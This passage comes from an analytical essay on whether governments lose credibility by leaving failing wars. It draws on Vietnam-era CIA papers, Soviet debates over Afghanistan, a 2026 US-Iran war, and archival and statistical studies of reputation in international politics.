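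The CIA returned to the question in a 33-page paper, "Implications of an Unfavorable Outcome in Vietnam", which its director, Richard Helms, sent to Johnson on 12 September 1967. It drew on the opinions of more than thirty CIA officials. The historian Mark Atwood Lawrence (2011), in *The Consequences of Defeat in Vietnam*, calls it the only detailed official study of the consequences of defeat made between the escalation of 1965 and the end of Johnson's presidency. The analysts expected the war to end in a negotiated compromise that would put the communists in power in the South, perhaps within a year of the end of the fighting. They thought Laos and Cambodia would follow. They thought Malaya, Burma, the Philippines and Indonesia would probably resist communism if the United States gave them fresh reassurance, and that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would stay aligned with the United States.

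They also addressed the argument about reputation, writing that most European allies would see that America's stake in Europe was "of a far different order of importance" and would not draw false analogies. They expected the Soviet Union to act with its usual caution. They thought some governments might even welcome an American defeat as a sign that Washington would use its power more responsibly and pay more attention to the rest of the world. They judged the risks "probably more limited and controllable than most previous argument has indicated".

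Summaries of the paper differ in emphasis. The State Department's *Editorial Note* calls the risks considerable and mentions "permanent damage" to the United States internationally, before giving the sentence about limited and controllable risks. Lawrence holds that the analysts did not expect permanent damage. The passages he quotes favour his reading. In one, the analysts write that great powers have repeatedly absorbed setbacks "without permanent diminution" of their later role. They did grant that defeat would dramatically demonstrate the limits of American power, and that some would find this encouraging.

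The agency's 1964 paper assumed a clear-cut communist victory, while its 1967 paper assumed a negotiated settlement. Kent's board had already said that a less definite ending would do less harm, so this difference may partly explain why the second paper predicted less damage to credibility. The agency may also have become more relaxed about credibility by 1967, because after two years of heavy fighting nobody could say that the United States had given up without a struggle.

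Almost nobody read the second paper at the time. Helms told Johnson that it would arrive in a sealed envelope and that no other official would see it. He insisted that it did not argue for ending the war and assured the president, "We are not defeatist out here." According to the CIA's own history of its dealings with Vietnam policymakers, Helms was mostly less aggressive with them than John McCone, an earlier director, so his caution may have been partly habit. Lawrence found no clear evidence of what Johnson thought of the paper. About two weeks after receiving it, according to News Sniffer's *Was the Vietnam War Necessary?*, Johnson warned the public in a speech that defeat would lead to regional and global catastrophe.

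Johnson may have thought the paper irrelevant because he still hoped to win, or he may have thought it wrong. In *Changing Course in Vietnam — or Not*, Lawrence adds that Johnson received a great many reports and was told in a good number of them that success was still possible. The analysts in 1964 and 1967 were all Americans predicting what foreigners would think, so their papers are evidence of what Johnson's government had reason to believe, not of what foreign observers would have concluded. Lawrence does, however, consider the 1967 forecast remarkably accurate given what happened after 1975.

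### Nixon on will and character

By April 1970 the United States was already reducing its forces in Vietnam. Richard Nixon opened the speech that the State Department printed as *The Cambodia Strike* by recalling that he had announced a further withdrawal ten days before. He then explained that he was sending troops into Cambodia because the North Vietnamese had bases there. The most famous passage, reproduced in *President Nixon's Speech on Cambodia, April 30, 1970*, makes the credibility argument. Nixon said that if the United States acted "like a pitiful, helpless giant" when it mattered, totalitarianism and anarchy would threaten free nations throughout the world. He also said the enemy was testing America's "will and character" and not its power.

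Nixon wanted to bring the troops home without appearing to have been driven out, a later form of the problem McNaughton had described with his "good doctor" comparison. His argument was also broader than McNaughton's. McNaughton had worried about what particular governments would expect in cases that concerned them, but Nixon named no country that would be attacked and no ally that would defect. Listeners in 1970 could not check his claim, because any later trouble anywhere could count as confirmation.

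Nixon gave the South Vietnamese far more prominence in public than McNaughton had in private. In *Cambodia Invasion*, another extract from the speech, he warns that an immediate exit would expose 18 million people to slaughter. McNaughton's 10% is a reason not to judge from speeches alone how much weight a government gives to each of its aims, though it doesn't prove that Nixon was insincere, since McNaughton served in a different administration.

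### What Moscow thought its friends would conclude

Soviet leaders had a similar discussion about Afghanistan, where their troops had been fighting since December 1979. Two records survive of the Politburo meeting of 13 November 1986: the top-secret working draft in the Wilson Center's *CPSU CC Politburo Meeting Minutes (excerpt)* (1986), and notes by Mikhail Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev (1986), in *Politburo on Afghanistan*. In both, Gorbachev complained that at this rate the war would last another twenty or thirty years, and asked for a withdrawal within two years.

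In both records, Gorbachev argued that staying in the war made the Soviet Union look weak. In the working draft, he asked whether the war was to go on forever as proof that Soviet troops were "not able to deal with the situation". In Chernyaev's record, he said the war was "casting doubt on our military capability". Ball had made the same argument to the American government twenty-one years earlier. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, added that the Americans wanted the war to drag on, and Gorbachev agreed. If they were right, the United States, the observer that mattered most to Moscow, was gaining more from the Soviet army's presence than it expected to gain from a withdrawal.

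Nobody at that meeting doubted that the war was failing. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev said that Soviet soldiers had at some point occupied every part of the country, but rebels still held most of it. He said the army could hold its present position, but the war would then go on for a long time. "We have lost the battle for the Afghan people," he said, according to the Wilson Center text.

Three months later, according to the University of Maryland's *Notes from Politburo Meeting, 23 February 1987 (Excerpt)* (1987), Gorbachev said the Soviet Union could leave Afghanistan quickly and blame the previous leadership, but that it must not. India would be concerned, and so would friends in Africa, who thought a quick exit would be a blow to Soviet authority among national liberation movements. They were telling Moscow that "imperialism will go on the offensive if you flee from Afghanistan". He then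 raised the problem at home, which was that a million soldiers had served in the war and, it turned out, "all in vain".

Gorbachev's evidence is better than Johnson's, because he claimed to be reporting what other countries had already said, while Johnson had guessed at what they would say. It is still not conclusive. Governments and movements that relied on Soviet help had every reason to tell Moscow that a retreat would be disastrous, and they lost nothing by saying so, whether or not they would have done anything differently afterwards.

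The warnings seem to have affected how the Soviets left more than whether they did. Three days later, according to the University of Maryland's *Notes from Politburo Meeting, 26 February 1987 (Excerpt)* (1987), Gorbachev called withdrawal "the only correct decision" and said that sending another 200,000 troops would mean the collapse of the whole cause. But he told his colleagues not to bring the advisers home too fast, because "everyone will see that we're running away".

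The last Soviet troops left in February 1989, about three months after the end of the two years Gorbachev had asked for. Concern for reputation was only one cause of the slow pace. Moscow also wanted to leave behind a friendly or at least neutral government, and that effort was going badly. In the University of Maryland's *Notes from Politburo Meeting, 21-22 May 1987 (Excerpt)* (1987), Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze reports very modest results from the policy of reconciling the Afghan factions. Gorbachev then asks what a withdrawal would mean if the Afghan army could not manage on its own. A government that cared nothing for its reputation might have delayed for the same reason.

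### The war with Iran

Only public statements and press reports are available for a war still in progress. The United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Donald Trump declared a ceasefire in April and signed a memorandum of understanding with Iran in June, but the conflict continued, and by the autumn the United States was blockading the country. On 3 November Trump's party lost both houses of Congress. Vice President JD Vance said the next day that "the reason we lost is the war", as Hürriyet Daily News reported, and Trump called this "largely true" because the war had raised petrol prices. Trump also said that, given the choice again, he would still attack Iran.

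At a hearing on 17 November, Senator Tom Cotton argued against leaving, according to an approving report in Townhall (2026), a conservative news site. He said the country needed "a victory strategy, not an exit strategy". He argued that leaving would let Iran control the Strait of Hormuz, let its allied militias control other waterways and let it rebuild its nuclear weapons programme. He blamed the June memorandum for giving Iran time to regroup and rearm.

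Cotton called withdrawal a surrender, and his reasons concerned a shipping lane, armed groups and a weapons programme rather than what China or Russia would conclude from it. Those reasons would matter just as much if no other government were watching, so evidence about reputation neither supports nor refutes his case. Under the earlier decision rule, he was claiming that success has a high value and that persistence has a good chance of achieving it. His claims depend on whether more fighting would keep the strait open and the nuclear programme shut down, and on how many lives and how much money that would take.

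Cotton asked the acting navy secretary, Hung Cao, whether pulling out would reduce the Navy's budget request. Cao replied that the Navy had submitted its previous request before the war began and needed the money to rebuild a worn-out fleet. His answer supports Cotton's narrow point about the budget, but it doesn't settle how much harm the war is doing in other ways. Democratic senators at the same hearing also asked about casualties and the readiness of American forces.

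Other supporters of the war came closer to an argument from resolve. In July Senator John Kennedy said that the United States should not "cut and run", as Schroppe (2026) reported in *John Kennedy says Trump should not 'cut and run' in Iran*. Townhall complained that Americans no longer seemed to have the stomach to see even a just war through. That is a complaint about national character, whereas the credibility argument depends on foreign governments noticing the weakness and exploiting it. Reason magazine published an article attacking hawks' obsession with credibility, which implies that some of them did make that argument about Iran.

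The arguments for leaving were mostly domestic and practical as well. Vance cited a pollster's finding that voters who had moved from Trump to the Democrats wanted an end to the war and more attention to living costs. In an Associated Press survey, about six in ten voters thought attacking Iran had been the wrong decision, though only about a third called the war crucial to their vote. *Trump's 'Stab-in-the-Back' Exit From Iran*, an opinion article in The American Conservative, adds the military argument that Iran would answer another major American offensive by setting the Middle East ablaze.

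People disagree about whether the war is failing. Cotton thinks it can be won, and Trump has spoken of a "total win" that Democrats in Congress might turn into a loss by cutting off the money. The American Conservative regards the war as a strategic defeat that Trump can't bring himself to admit. Anonymous sources told CNN that some Republicans blamed Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for overstating the chances of a quick victory. Vance's remark about the election doesn't resolve this disagreement, because an unpopular war can still be succeeding.

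In late November 2026 the United States was building up its forces and expanding the blockade, but Trump had neither made peace nor begun another major round of fighting. He told the New York Post that the war had funding through January, when the Democrats take control of Congress. The American Conservative suggests that he could then let them end the war and blame them for it. It says he delayed because simply going home would make him feel that he had "slunk away a loser". If that is right, he was concerned about his own reputation rather than the country's.

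### Whether officials meant what they said

A leader who says that the country's credibility requires more fighting may believe it. He may also be using the claim to hide another reason for the war, or to protect his party and himself. The secret papers are strong evidence that American officials in 1965 did not invent the argument for the public. McNaughton was writing to McNamara, who didn't need a slogan, and he ranked reputation above aims that would have sounded better in a speech. Rusk made his remark about the communists in a private meeting. Johnson later wrote in his memoir, extracted in *Johnson Recalls His Decision to Commit Troops (1965)*, that this worry "lay at the heart of our Vietnam policy". The memoir is weak corroboration by itself, since Johnson was defending his record and may have taken Rusk's words from the notes of the meeting.

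However, officials also wrote private papers with readers in mind. An assistant secretary who wants his memorandum to succeed will choose reasons that his superiors already accept. Lawrence describes Johnson as a president who surrounded himself with yes-men and quickly banished dissenters, and Helms's covering note shows how anxious that made an official with unwelcome findings. Some of the agreement in the files may therefore come from officials repeating what they thought the president wanted to hear.

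Historians have made the strongest case that party and personal standing mattered. Fredrik Logevall argues in *Choosing War* that for Johnson and his advisers, credibility meant the country's, the Democratic Party's and their own. Leslie Gelb and Richard Betts argue in *The Irony of Vietnam* that successive presidents did roughly the minimum needed to avoid losing, often without expecting to win, partly because they feared the reaction at home. The documents give both arguments some support. McNaughton's list of audiences includes the American public. At the July meeting, Bundy summed up by saying that "the world, the country, and the VN" would react with alarm to an exit, and Johnson also wrote in his memoir of the results "in our country and throughout the world".

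These motives are hard to separate because in 1965 they were all reasons to send troops, whether the president feared Moscow's contempt or the Republicans. Nixon said in his Cambodia speech that he had "rejected all political considerations" and would rather serve one term than see America become a second-rate power. That doesn't reveal his motive, because he would have said it whether or not he was sincere.

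A better test is how leaders treat evidence about foreign opinion. A leader whose real concern is what observers will think should want to find out, and should be relieved to hear that the damage to reputation would be limited. According to Lawrence, the Johnson administration studied the question in detail once in more than three years of major war, and the president left no sign that the answer interested him. That could mean his concern was mainly domestic, but it fits equally well with a sincere belief so firm that he saw no need to check it. Gorbachev, by contrast, told his colleagues that India and the African states would object to withdrawal, and three days later still called it the only correct decision.

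The Iran war may in time give historians a clearer case, because the motives there now conflict. After November 2026 Vance could tell Trump that ending the war was in his party's interest, while Trump's dislike of looking like a loser still gave him a reason to continue. If Trump continues even though the war loses his party votes, party advantage will be a poor explanation. Only papers that nobody outside the government has yet seen could then help show whether he was protecting his own pride, the country's reputation, or the strait and the nuclear restrictions that Cotton talked about.

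## Archival studies of what adversaries and allies concluded

Johnson, Nixon and Gorbachev all predicted what foreign governments would think if their country gave up a war. Several political scientists have studied what foreign governments actually concluded when a rival or an ally backed down. Jonathan Mercer, Ted Hopf and Daryl Press found that governments seldom expected a state that had yielded once to yield again. *Fighting for credibility* summarises the sceptical view that grew out of their work, in which adversaries judge American threats by power and interests rather than past conduct. Iain Henry studied allies and found that many wanted the United States to be less firm than it was.

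### Character and circumstances

In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Mercer borrowed from social psychology the idea that people tend to explain unwelcome conduct by the other person's character and welcome conduct by circumstances. We think another driver selfish if he refuses to let us into a queue of traffic, but if he lets us in, we may think he had nowhere to go anyway.

Mercer defines a reputation as a judgement of someone's character that observers use to predict or explain that person's later behaviour. He argues that behaviour observers welcome can't create a reputation, because they attribute it to circumstances rather than character. He derives four predictions from this argument and the assumption that governments usually want their adversaries to yield and their allies to stand firm.

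| What a government sees | Its explanation | Resulting reputation |
|---|---|---|
| An adversary stands firm (unwelcome) | Character | The adversary can gain a reputation for resolve |
| An adversary yields (welcome) | Circumstances | No reputation for weakness |
| An ally stands firm (welcome) | Circumstances | No reputation for resolve |
| An ally yields (unwelcome) | Character | The ally can gain a reputation for weakness |

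When a state leaves a failing war, its adversaries are glad, so on Mercer's theory they will explain the exit by the terrain, the hopeless local ally or the small stakes, and will not expect the state to back down in the next dispute. Its allies are sorry, so they may decide that it deserts its friends. If that is right, Johnson had less reason to worry about what the Soviet Union would conclude from a withdrawal from Vietnam than about what Thailand would.

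The predictions about allies seem to give a state a reason to stay, because allies will blame it for leaving even though they would never have credited it for staying. Mercer disagreed. According to Iain Henry's *What Allies Want* (2020), Mercer argued that allies who blame a retreat on character do not always expect another one. He also thought that fighting could not improve allies' opinion of a state, because they assume that its interests and capabilities decide what it does, and he thought that "there probably will not be any future costs".

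Mercer's psychological theory doesn't establish that last claim, because it covers how allies explain things and the claim is about what they do. He may not need the claim for a failing war, since on his theory staying earns no credit and only postpones the blame.

Mercer concluded that fighting for a reputation for resolve is "unnecessary" with adversaries and "unwise" with allies (quoted in Luis Simón's 2021 *Article Review 1063*, a review of Henry's article). He considered it unnecessary with adversaries because a state that yields does not gain a reputation with them for lacking resolve, so it has no damage to prevent. His theory still allows that a state can gain a reputation for resolve with its adversaries by fighting, and that this might deter them.

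Mercer tested these predictions against those of deterrence theory in three crises before the First World War: the First Moroccan Crisis of 1905–06, the Bosnian crisis of 1908–09 and the Agadir crisis of 1911. In the Bosnian crisis, Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia-Herzegovina in 1908. Russia, still weak after its defeat by Japan, gave way the next year when Germany backed Austria. Deterrence theory predicts that everyone would then think Russia irresolute. Mercer's theory predicts that Austria and Germany would attribute Russia's retreat to its circumstances, and that only Russia's friends might blame its character.

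Across these crises and the Korean War, Mercer found that leaders worried about their own reputations but that "their worries were often mistaken" (quoted in Appel, 2013, *America's Reputation Isn't On The Line*). Leaders did not assume that a government that had been irresolute would be irresolute again.

Three crises among the same few powers are a small sample. They also ended without a war between those powers, so they can't show what Germany would have concluded if Russia had fought for five years and then withdrawn.

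Failing wars pose a further difficulty because an adversary may not want the state to leave. Gromyko believed that the Americans wanted the Soviet army to stay in Afghanistan. If he was right, Mercer's predictions are reversed. The Americans would have attributed Soviet persistence to circumstances and given Moscow no credit for it. They would have attributed the unwelcome exit to character, although the trait they saw might have been good sense rather than weakness. Henry raises the same possibility about China, which may not object to American resolve in the Middle East if it keeps American forces out of Asia. Mercer mentioned such cases briefly, Henry notes, and called wanting an adversary to fight a "peculiar desire", but the desire is less peculiar when the adversary is losing.

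### What Soviet leaders learned from Vietnam

Hopf's *Peripheral Visions* (1994) examines what Soviet leaders, the observers American presidents worried about most, inferred from American gains and losses in the Third World between 1965 and 1990. Hopf found that they drew no conclusions from these outcomes about how the United States would behave in Europe or East Asia. This is evidence against the second of the four steps, in which observers apply what they have learned to other disputes.

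The Vietnam finding also bears on the first step, that observers read leaving a war as a sign of low resolve. A New Republic article written after the American withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021 reports Mercer's description of Hopf's work. By that account, the Soviet Union was surprised that the United States had sacrificed so much for something so marginal to its interests, and did not see the retreat from Vietnam as weakness. The war may therefore have raised the Soviet estimate of American resolve even though the United States lost.

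McNaughton could have cited Hopf's finding in support of his "good doctor" argument, since South Vietnam fell and the United States kept its reputation. The finding concerns a country that left after years of heavy losses, so it can't show how Moscow would have interpreted the early exit that Ball recommended in 1965. But it gives little support to staying in a war once a government has fought hard. By 1969 the United States had sent more than half a million troops to Vietnam. If Soviet leaders found that sacrifice surprisingly large, another few years of it probably taught them little more about American resolve.

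### Press on power and interests

Press compared two accounts of how leaders decide whether to believe a threat, first in *The Credibility of Power* (2004) and again in his book *Calculating Credibility* (2005). In the "past actions" account, leaders look at whether the threatening state has kept its commitments. In the "current calculus" account, they look at whether it has the power to carry out the threat without unacceptable losses and enough at stake to want to.

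Press's earliest cases were the "appeasement" crises of the 1930s, in which he studied German decision-making. Britain and France agreed at Munich in September 1938 that Germany could take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia, and they did not fight when Germany occupied Prague the following March. If past actions affect credibility, German leaders should have taken Allied threats less seriously after each concession. Press found that they instead judged the threats by the military balance, believing them while it favoured the Allies and dismissing them once it favoured Germany.

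This evidence has a weakness. The Allies' record was getting worse while the balance was moving towards Germany, so both accounts predict that German leaders would come to fear the Allies less. To tell the accounts apart, Press had to rely on the reasons German leaders gave, which were about the military situation.

The two accounts make more clearly different predictions about the Berlin crises of 1958–61. Press's book examines how American and British officials judged Soviet threats in those years, and how American officials judged them during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Nikita Khrushchev twice set a deadline for changing the status of West Berlin and let it pass, while the Soviet nuclear arsenal was growing. The past-actions account predicts that Western officials would have found each new Soviet threat less believable, whereas the current-calculus account predicts that they would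 have taken each one at least as seriously as the last.

According to The New Republic, when the Soviets backed down over Berlin and Cuba, it never seemed to affect what American leaders expected of them afterwards. Yet those leaders were preoccupied with how their own conduct would look in Moscow. Press concluded that "blood and wealth spent to maintain a country's record for keeping commitments are wasted".

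Press studied threats made in crises, so applying his conclusion to failing wars is an extrapolation. If leaders judge a state by its present power and interests, leaving a failing war could make its threats more believable by freeing the troops tied down there. The same reasoning can also count against the departing state, since observers may conclude from a long defeat that its army is worse than they had thought, as Ball feared. But they would conclude this because the state was losing, and staying in the war while continuing to lose would not change their minds.

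### Whether crisis records hide reputation

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think that the sceptics looked for reputation where they were least likely to find it. Governments can't observe how much another state cares about an island or a city, so they have to estimate it, and the state's behaviour in earlier disputes is some of the best evidence they have. An official who watches a country give up one colony after another may decide that it doesn't value its colonies much. In a later crisis over an island, he writes only that the country has little interest in it. A historian who reads his memorandum will count it as evidence that officials judge resolve by current circumstances rather than past behaviour, even though this official inferred the country's interests from its record.

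The second part of the objection is that reputation should have most effect on whether a crisis happens at all. Before a crisis, a government considering a challenge has little to go on except indirect signs such as past behaviour. Once the crisis begins, it can watch the other side's diplomats and see whether their country's fleet has sailed. Officials discuss this new information, so their papers stop mentioning past behaviour. A scholar who studies only crises will also miss the ones that a good reputation prevented.

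One example is the Falkland Islands, a British possession in the South Atlantic that Argentina had claimed for decades. Argentina's foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, pointed to Britain's record from the Suez Crisis of 1956 to Rhodesia, where it had abandoned 600,000 of its subjects, and concluded that Britain would respond to a challenge by negotiating. Argentina invaded in April 1982. After that, Argentine representatives kept insisting that Britain did not value the islands enough to fight for them, but they no longer discussed its colonial record, so a historian who began with the files from the day of the invasion would find a great deal about British interests and nothing about Suez.

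The Falklands case contradicts Mercer's prediction that an adversary who yields gains no reputation for weakness. Argentine leaders welcomed British concessions but still used them to predict what Britain would do next. Suez is especially relevant to failing wars because Britain invaded Egypt alongside France and Israel, then withdrew under American pressure. Costa Méndez, the Argentine foreign minister, evidently gave more weight to the withdrawal than to the invasion.

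Argentine leaders, however, also had recent evidence that Britain cared little about the Falklands, including its 1981 announcement that it would withdraw HMS Endurance, its patrol ship in the South Atlantic. Press could fairly count that as support for his current calculus theory. The Argentine inference was also narrow, because it went from Britain's conduct over its colonies to its likely conduct over what looked like another colony. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo note that Argentina then discovered that the British did not think of the Falklands as a colony.

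They suggest that Argentina might never have invaded if Britain had been resolute in the earlier cases. That may be true, but Britain would have had to fight in places like Rhodesia to appear resolute, and those wars could easily have been longer and bloodier than the Falklands War. The example supports the first three of the four steps but leaves doubt about the fourth, whether the loss is worse than staying.

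Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also cite Saddam Hussein, who said that "all strong men have an Achilles heel" and that the United States had left Lebanon as soon as some marines were killed. The withdrawal from Lebanon helped persuade him that the Americans would not accept the losses needed to overthrow him, as did their decision not to march on Baghdad in 1991, their withdrawal from Somalia after 1993 and their reluctance to risk casualties over Kosovo in 1999. He thought differently of Iran, which had fought him through most of the 1980s and had shown, in Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's summary, great resolve but much less military skill.

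Johnson feared this kind of inference, because Saddam attributed two American withdrawals to American character and expected the same weakness in his own confrontation with the United States. However, he also saw that weakness in the wars over Kuwait and Kosovo, which the United States had won. He may already have decided that Americans were soft, in which case staying longer in Lebanon would not have changed his mind. The New Republic objects that Saddam was badly wrong about the United States. He was, but this does not support the sceptics' case, since a mistaken belief can start a war as easily as a correct one.

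Press wrote that if a decision-maker used an adversary's history of keeping commitments to assess its interests or power, this would be evidence that reputations matter. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo agree, but they object that he mostly checked whether leaders cited past crises when predicting what an adversary would do, and paid much less attention to how those leaders had estimated its interests.

Press's findings on Berlin partly answer the objection that a state's past concessions shape what others believe about its interests, even when officials do not mention them. If so, each of Khrushchev's retreats should have led Western officials to think he cared less about Berlin than he claimed, yet they kept taking his threats seriously. The objection can explain why officials did not mention his record, but it explains less well why their estimates of how much he cared did not fall.

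Someone who believes reputation matters could reply that the estimates would have been even higher if Khrushchev had never backed down. Documents can't settle this, because they can't show what the estimates would have been in that case. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo therefore turned to statistics and found that states that had recently yielded faced new challenges about twice as often.

Critics of the sceptics also ask why so many leaders would make sacrifices to protect a reputation that did not exist. Sceptics can answer with the Berlin evidence. American leaders worried a great deal about their own record but took little notice of the Soviet one, so leaders can evidently worry about their reputation even when their counterparts are not judging them by their past actions. According to *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, newer books are moving towards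 agreement that reputation matters under certain conditions, but scholars still know little about the psychology of the people who judge it.

### Allies who feared too much resolve

When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, Secretary of State Dean Acheson was certain that American credibility with Western European allies was at stake. *The Cult of "Credibility"*, in The American Conservative, quotes Mercer's finding that the French instead feared that American resolve would lead to a major war over a place of no strategic importance.

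Henry, however, cites Thomas Christensen's finding that European allies at first welcomed the decision to defend South Korea and only later worried that the Americans would either waste their strength in an unimportant area or set off a third world war. Many Asian governments strongly supported the intervention. An ally could thus be reassured when a war began but alarmed as it continued, which complicates the argument that fighting on reassures allies.

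Henry built a theory on reactions of this kind. He thinks a state wants its ally to be reliable, meaning that the two agree on which interests matter most and how to pursue them. Deterrence theorists and Mercer both assume instead that a state wants its ally to be loyal to everyone. An unreliable ally may abandon its partner in a war or drag its partner into one, and scholars call the second risk entrapment. A government that fears entrapment will be pleased to see its protector refuse to support a reckless ally.

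He tested this on the First Taiwan Strait Crisis, using Australian archives and American ones, including the papers of Eisenhower and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles. On 3 September 1954 communist China began shelling Quemoy, a small island close to the mainland, which Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government on Taiwan still held. Dulles thought that a retreat would have disastrous consequences in Korea, Japan, Taiwan and the Philippines, but also that defending Quemoy might require nuclear weapons. In February 1955 Eisenhower told Winston Churchill that these Asian peoples were "watching nervously to see what we do next".

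Japan was nervous that the United States would fight over the islands. The American embassy in Tokyo reported a "desire for peace at almost any price" and judged that the Japanese cared little about which side lost face. The ambassador, John Allison, expected them to greet the loss of the islands with relief, and perhaps praise, if the United States stood aside. If it used nuclear weapons, he thought Japan might turn neutral and ask American forces to leave.

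Four other allies also wanted the United States to be less firm. The British and the New Zealanders objected to an American plan to guarantee Quemoy publicly, and the Americans withdrew the public promise they had made to Chiang. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, said that "not one percent of British people" would support a war over the islands. Australia also lobbied against the guarantee, and Canada warned that the Americans would fight alone if they used nuclear weapons on China. None of the five allies seems to have concluded that the United States would let them down because it was willing to let Chiang down.

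The Philippines and South Korea wanted the United States to stand firm, and they behaved much as Mercer's theory predicts. They took little comfort from American support for Taiwan, such as the defence treaty signed that December, and treated each sign of hesitation as a warning. Felino Neri, an adviser to the Philippine president, told American diplomats that a retreat from the islands "means a retreat in all of Asia".

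The warnings from South Korea and the Philippines should be read with some caution. South Korea had a reason to exaggerate the danger of retreat, because it hoped that a wider war would let it resume its own fight against the North. The Philippine foreign secretary said in January 1955 that the whole free world's faith in America would depend on how it handled an attack near the Tachen Islands, another Nationalist outpost. The next month the Americans helped the Nationalists evacuate the Tachens, and American officials recorded no "serious reactions" in the Philippines. Neither country had another protector to turn to, so even if they had been disappointed, they could have done little about it.

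In April Eisenhower decided not to defend the remaining islands and tried to persuade Chiang to leave them. Chiang refused, and the crisis eased when China offered to negotiate. The allies therefore never had to judge an American retreat from Quemoy. Henry's evidence, much of it from the reports of American diplomats, shows what the allies wanted beforehand.

Henry's study includes one case in which allies judged a retreat that had already happened. Earlier in 1954 the United States had talked of fighting in Indochina and then held back. Its allies had noticed the belligerent talk and expected more of it over Taiwan, rather than another retreat. Henry takes this as some support for Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, because the allies had already taken into account what they learned about American interests before the new crisis began.

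Simón argues that the case may not be a fair test of how allies react to a broken commitment, because the treaty with Taiwan deliberately left unclear whether it covered the islands. Henry's theory also doesn't explain how allies judge their protector's commitments to others in peacetime, which Simón considers arguably more important for understanding whether they trust its guarantees. Simón adds that an ally may tolerate a great deal of timidity or aggression by its protector in a distant region, as long as the protector's forces remain available to defend the ally. Henry has since examined more episodes in *Reliability and Alliance Interdependence*, a book on American alliances in Asia after 1949.

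The danger of nuclear war also made the islands an unusual case. Allies had good reason to fear entrapment in 1955, but they would have less reason to fear it in a failing war that shows no sign of spreading. They might still want such a war to end because it uses up troops and money that could protect them. Henry notes that Asian allies reacted differently from European ones during the Vietnam War, as Ball had told Johnson they would.

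Allies sometimes become alarmed when the United States pulls back. After American forces left South Korea in 1949 and Washington wavered over Taiwan, Japan sent a secret delegation in May 1950 to say that it wanted American troops to stay on its soil after the occupation ended. When President Jimmy Carter planned to reduce the American force in South Korea in the 1970s, Japan began to cooperate more closely with Seoul. In both cases Japan worried that it might be next, but its response did the United States little harm because it sought closer ties with either the United States or another American ally.

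## Statistical studies of who is challenged after backing down

Political scientists have counted disputes from nearly two centuries to find out whether states that back down are usually challenged more afterwards. The counts support the credibility argument better than the archival evidence does. However, they mostly cover states that gave way without fighting, whereas a government that leaves a failing war has usually fought for years.

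### How researchers count challenges

A typical study takes every pair of states in every year and records whether one challenged the other. Each pair appears twice, because Argentina challenging Britain is a different event from Britain challenging Argentina. The study also records what the potential target did in earlier disputes and other factors that might lead to a challenge, such as a shared border. A statistical model then estimates how much the target's past conduct changes the chance of a challenge, holding those other factors constant.

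Studies need to record who started each dispute, because states that have lost wars may start disputes themselves. Pickering (2002), in *War-Weariness and Cumulative Effects*, found that states intervened abroad more often as they won more wars, but also as they lost more. A researcher who recorded only that a dispute had occurred might mistake some of a loser's own interventions for attempts by others to exploit its weakness.

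### Repeat opponents

Paul Huth did much of the early work. He studied a narrower kind of event, in which a challenger threatens one state and another state, the defender, warns the challenger off. He and Bruce Russett found 58 such cases since 1885. Huth asked whether the defender's warning was less likely to work if the defender had behaved badly in an earlier crisis.

Fearon (1994) explains in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* that Huth sorted defenders' past conduct into three kinds: bullying an opponent into retreating, giving way to avoid a fight, and bargaining firmly but flexibly to a stalemate. Conduct towards other states made no difference to whether a defender's warning worked. But when a defender had faced the same challenger before, its warning was more likely to fail if it had given way or bullied last time.

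The credibility argument predicts the result for giving way but not the result for bullying, because a state that has forced an opponent to retreat should look resolute. Huth explained the bullying result by arguing that a humiliated challenger is unhappy with the outcome and determined not to retreat again.

Fearon reanalysed the 58 cases and found that Huth's model had in effect compared each kind of past conduct with having had no earlier crisis. Warnings failed in only 2 of the 18 cases where the two states had no earlier crisis, but in 18 of the 40 where they had one, so almost any past conduct would have looked harmful. When Fearon compared the three kinds of conduct with each other, he calculated a one-in-three chance of seeing differences that large if conduct had no effect. He concluded that past conduct might matter but that these data could not establish it.

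He suggested that an earlier crisis matters because it shows that both states care about the issue. A challenger that returns to the same dispute already expects resistance, so it learns little from a warning.

Later studies did not settle the disagreement. Huth, Gelpi and Bennett examined 97 confrontations between great powers from 1816 to 1984 and found considerable support for deterrence theory. Vesna Danilovic found that a defender's interests in a dispute predicted the success of its warning better than its reputation did. In *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence*, she also counted compromise as a middle outcome, whereas earlier researchers had classed each case as a success or a failure. According to Sartori, Huth concluded in 1997 that reputations were most likely to matter when the new dispute involved the same adversary or the same region.

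### Why crises are a misleading sample

All of these studies looked at crises that had already begun. Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, showed that looking only at such crises can make a good reputation appear worthless, or even harmful.

Suppose 100 governments are tempted to challenge a defender. Twenty are willing to fight for the prize, and the other eighty will try only if they expect no resistance. If they think the defender is soft, all 100 challenge it. When the defender unexpectedly threatens to fight, the eighty opportunists back off, so its threats work 80% of the time. If they think the defender is firm, only the twenty determined governments challenge it, and none of them backs off. Its threats then fail every time, even though its reputation has prevented eighty challenges. A researcher who studied only the crises would conclude that it is better to look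 soft.

Fearon illustrates this with two German decisions. In the Venezuelan debt dispute of 1903, Germany used gunboats to press Venezuela for payment because German diplomats expected the United States not to resist. The Americans then massed warships in the Caribbean, and Germany accepted arbitration, although it had no strong reason to believe that Theodore Roosevelt would go to war. In July 1914 the German chancellor apparently thought Russia about as likely to fight as to stand aside, and backed Austria anyway. Russia's mobilisation was a more believable threat than the American one and convinced the Germans that Russia would fight, but it did not stop them, because they had already accepted that risk.

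Fearon found a similar pattern in Huth and Russett's cases since 1945. Warnings worked in 12 of 15 cases when the defender had nuclear weapons, and in 2 of 9 when it did not. He doubts that fear of nuclear attack persuaded many of these challengers to retreat. He argues that governments usually challenged nuclear powers only over issues they thought those powers cared little about, and were ready to give up if they met resistance.

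A study of reputation should therefore count the states that never faced a challenge as well as those that did.

### What happens to states that yield

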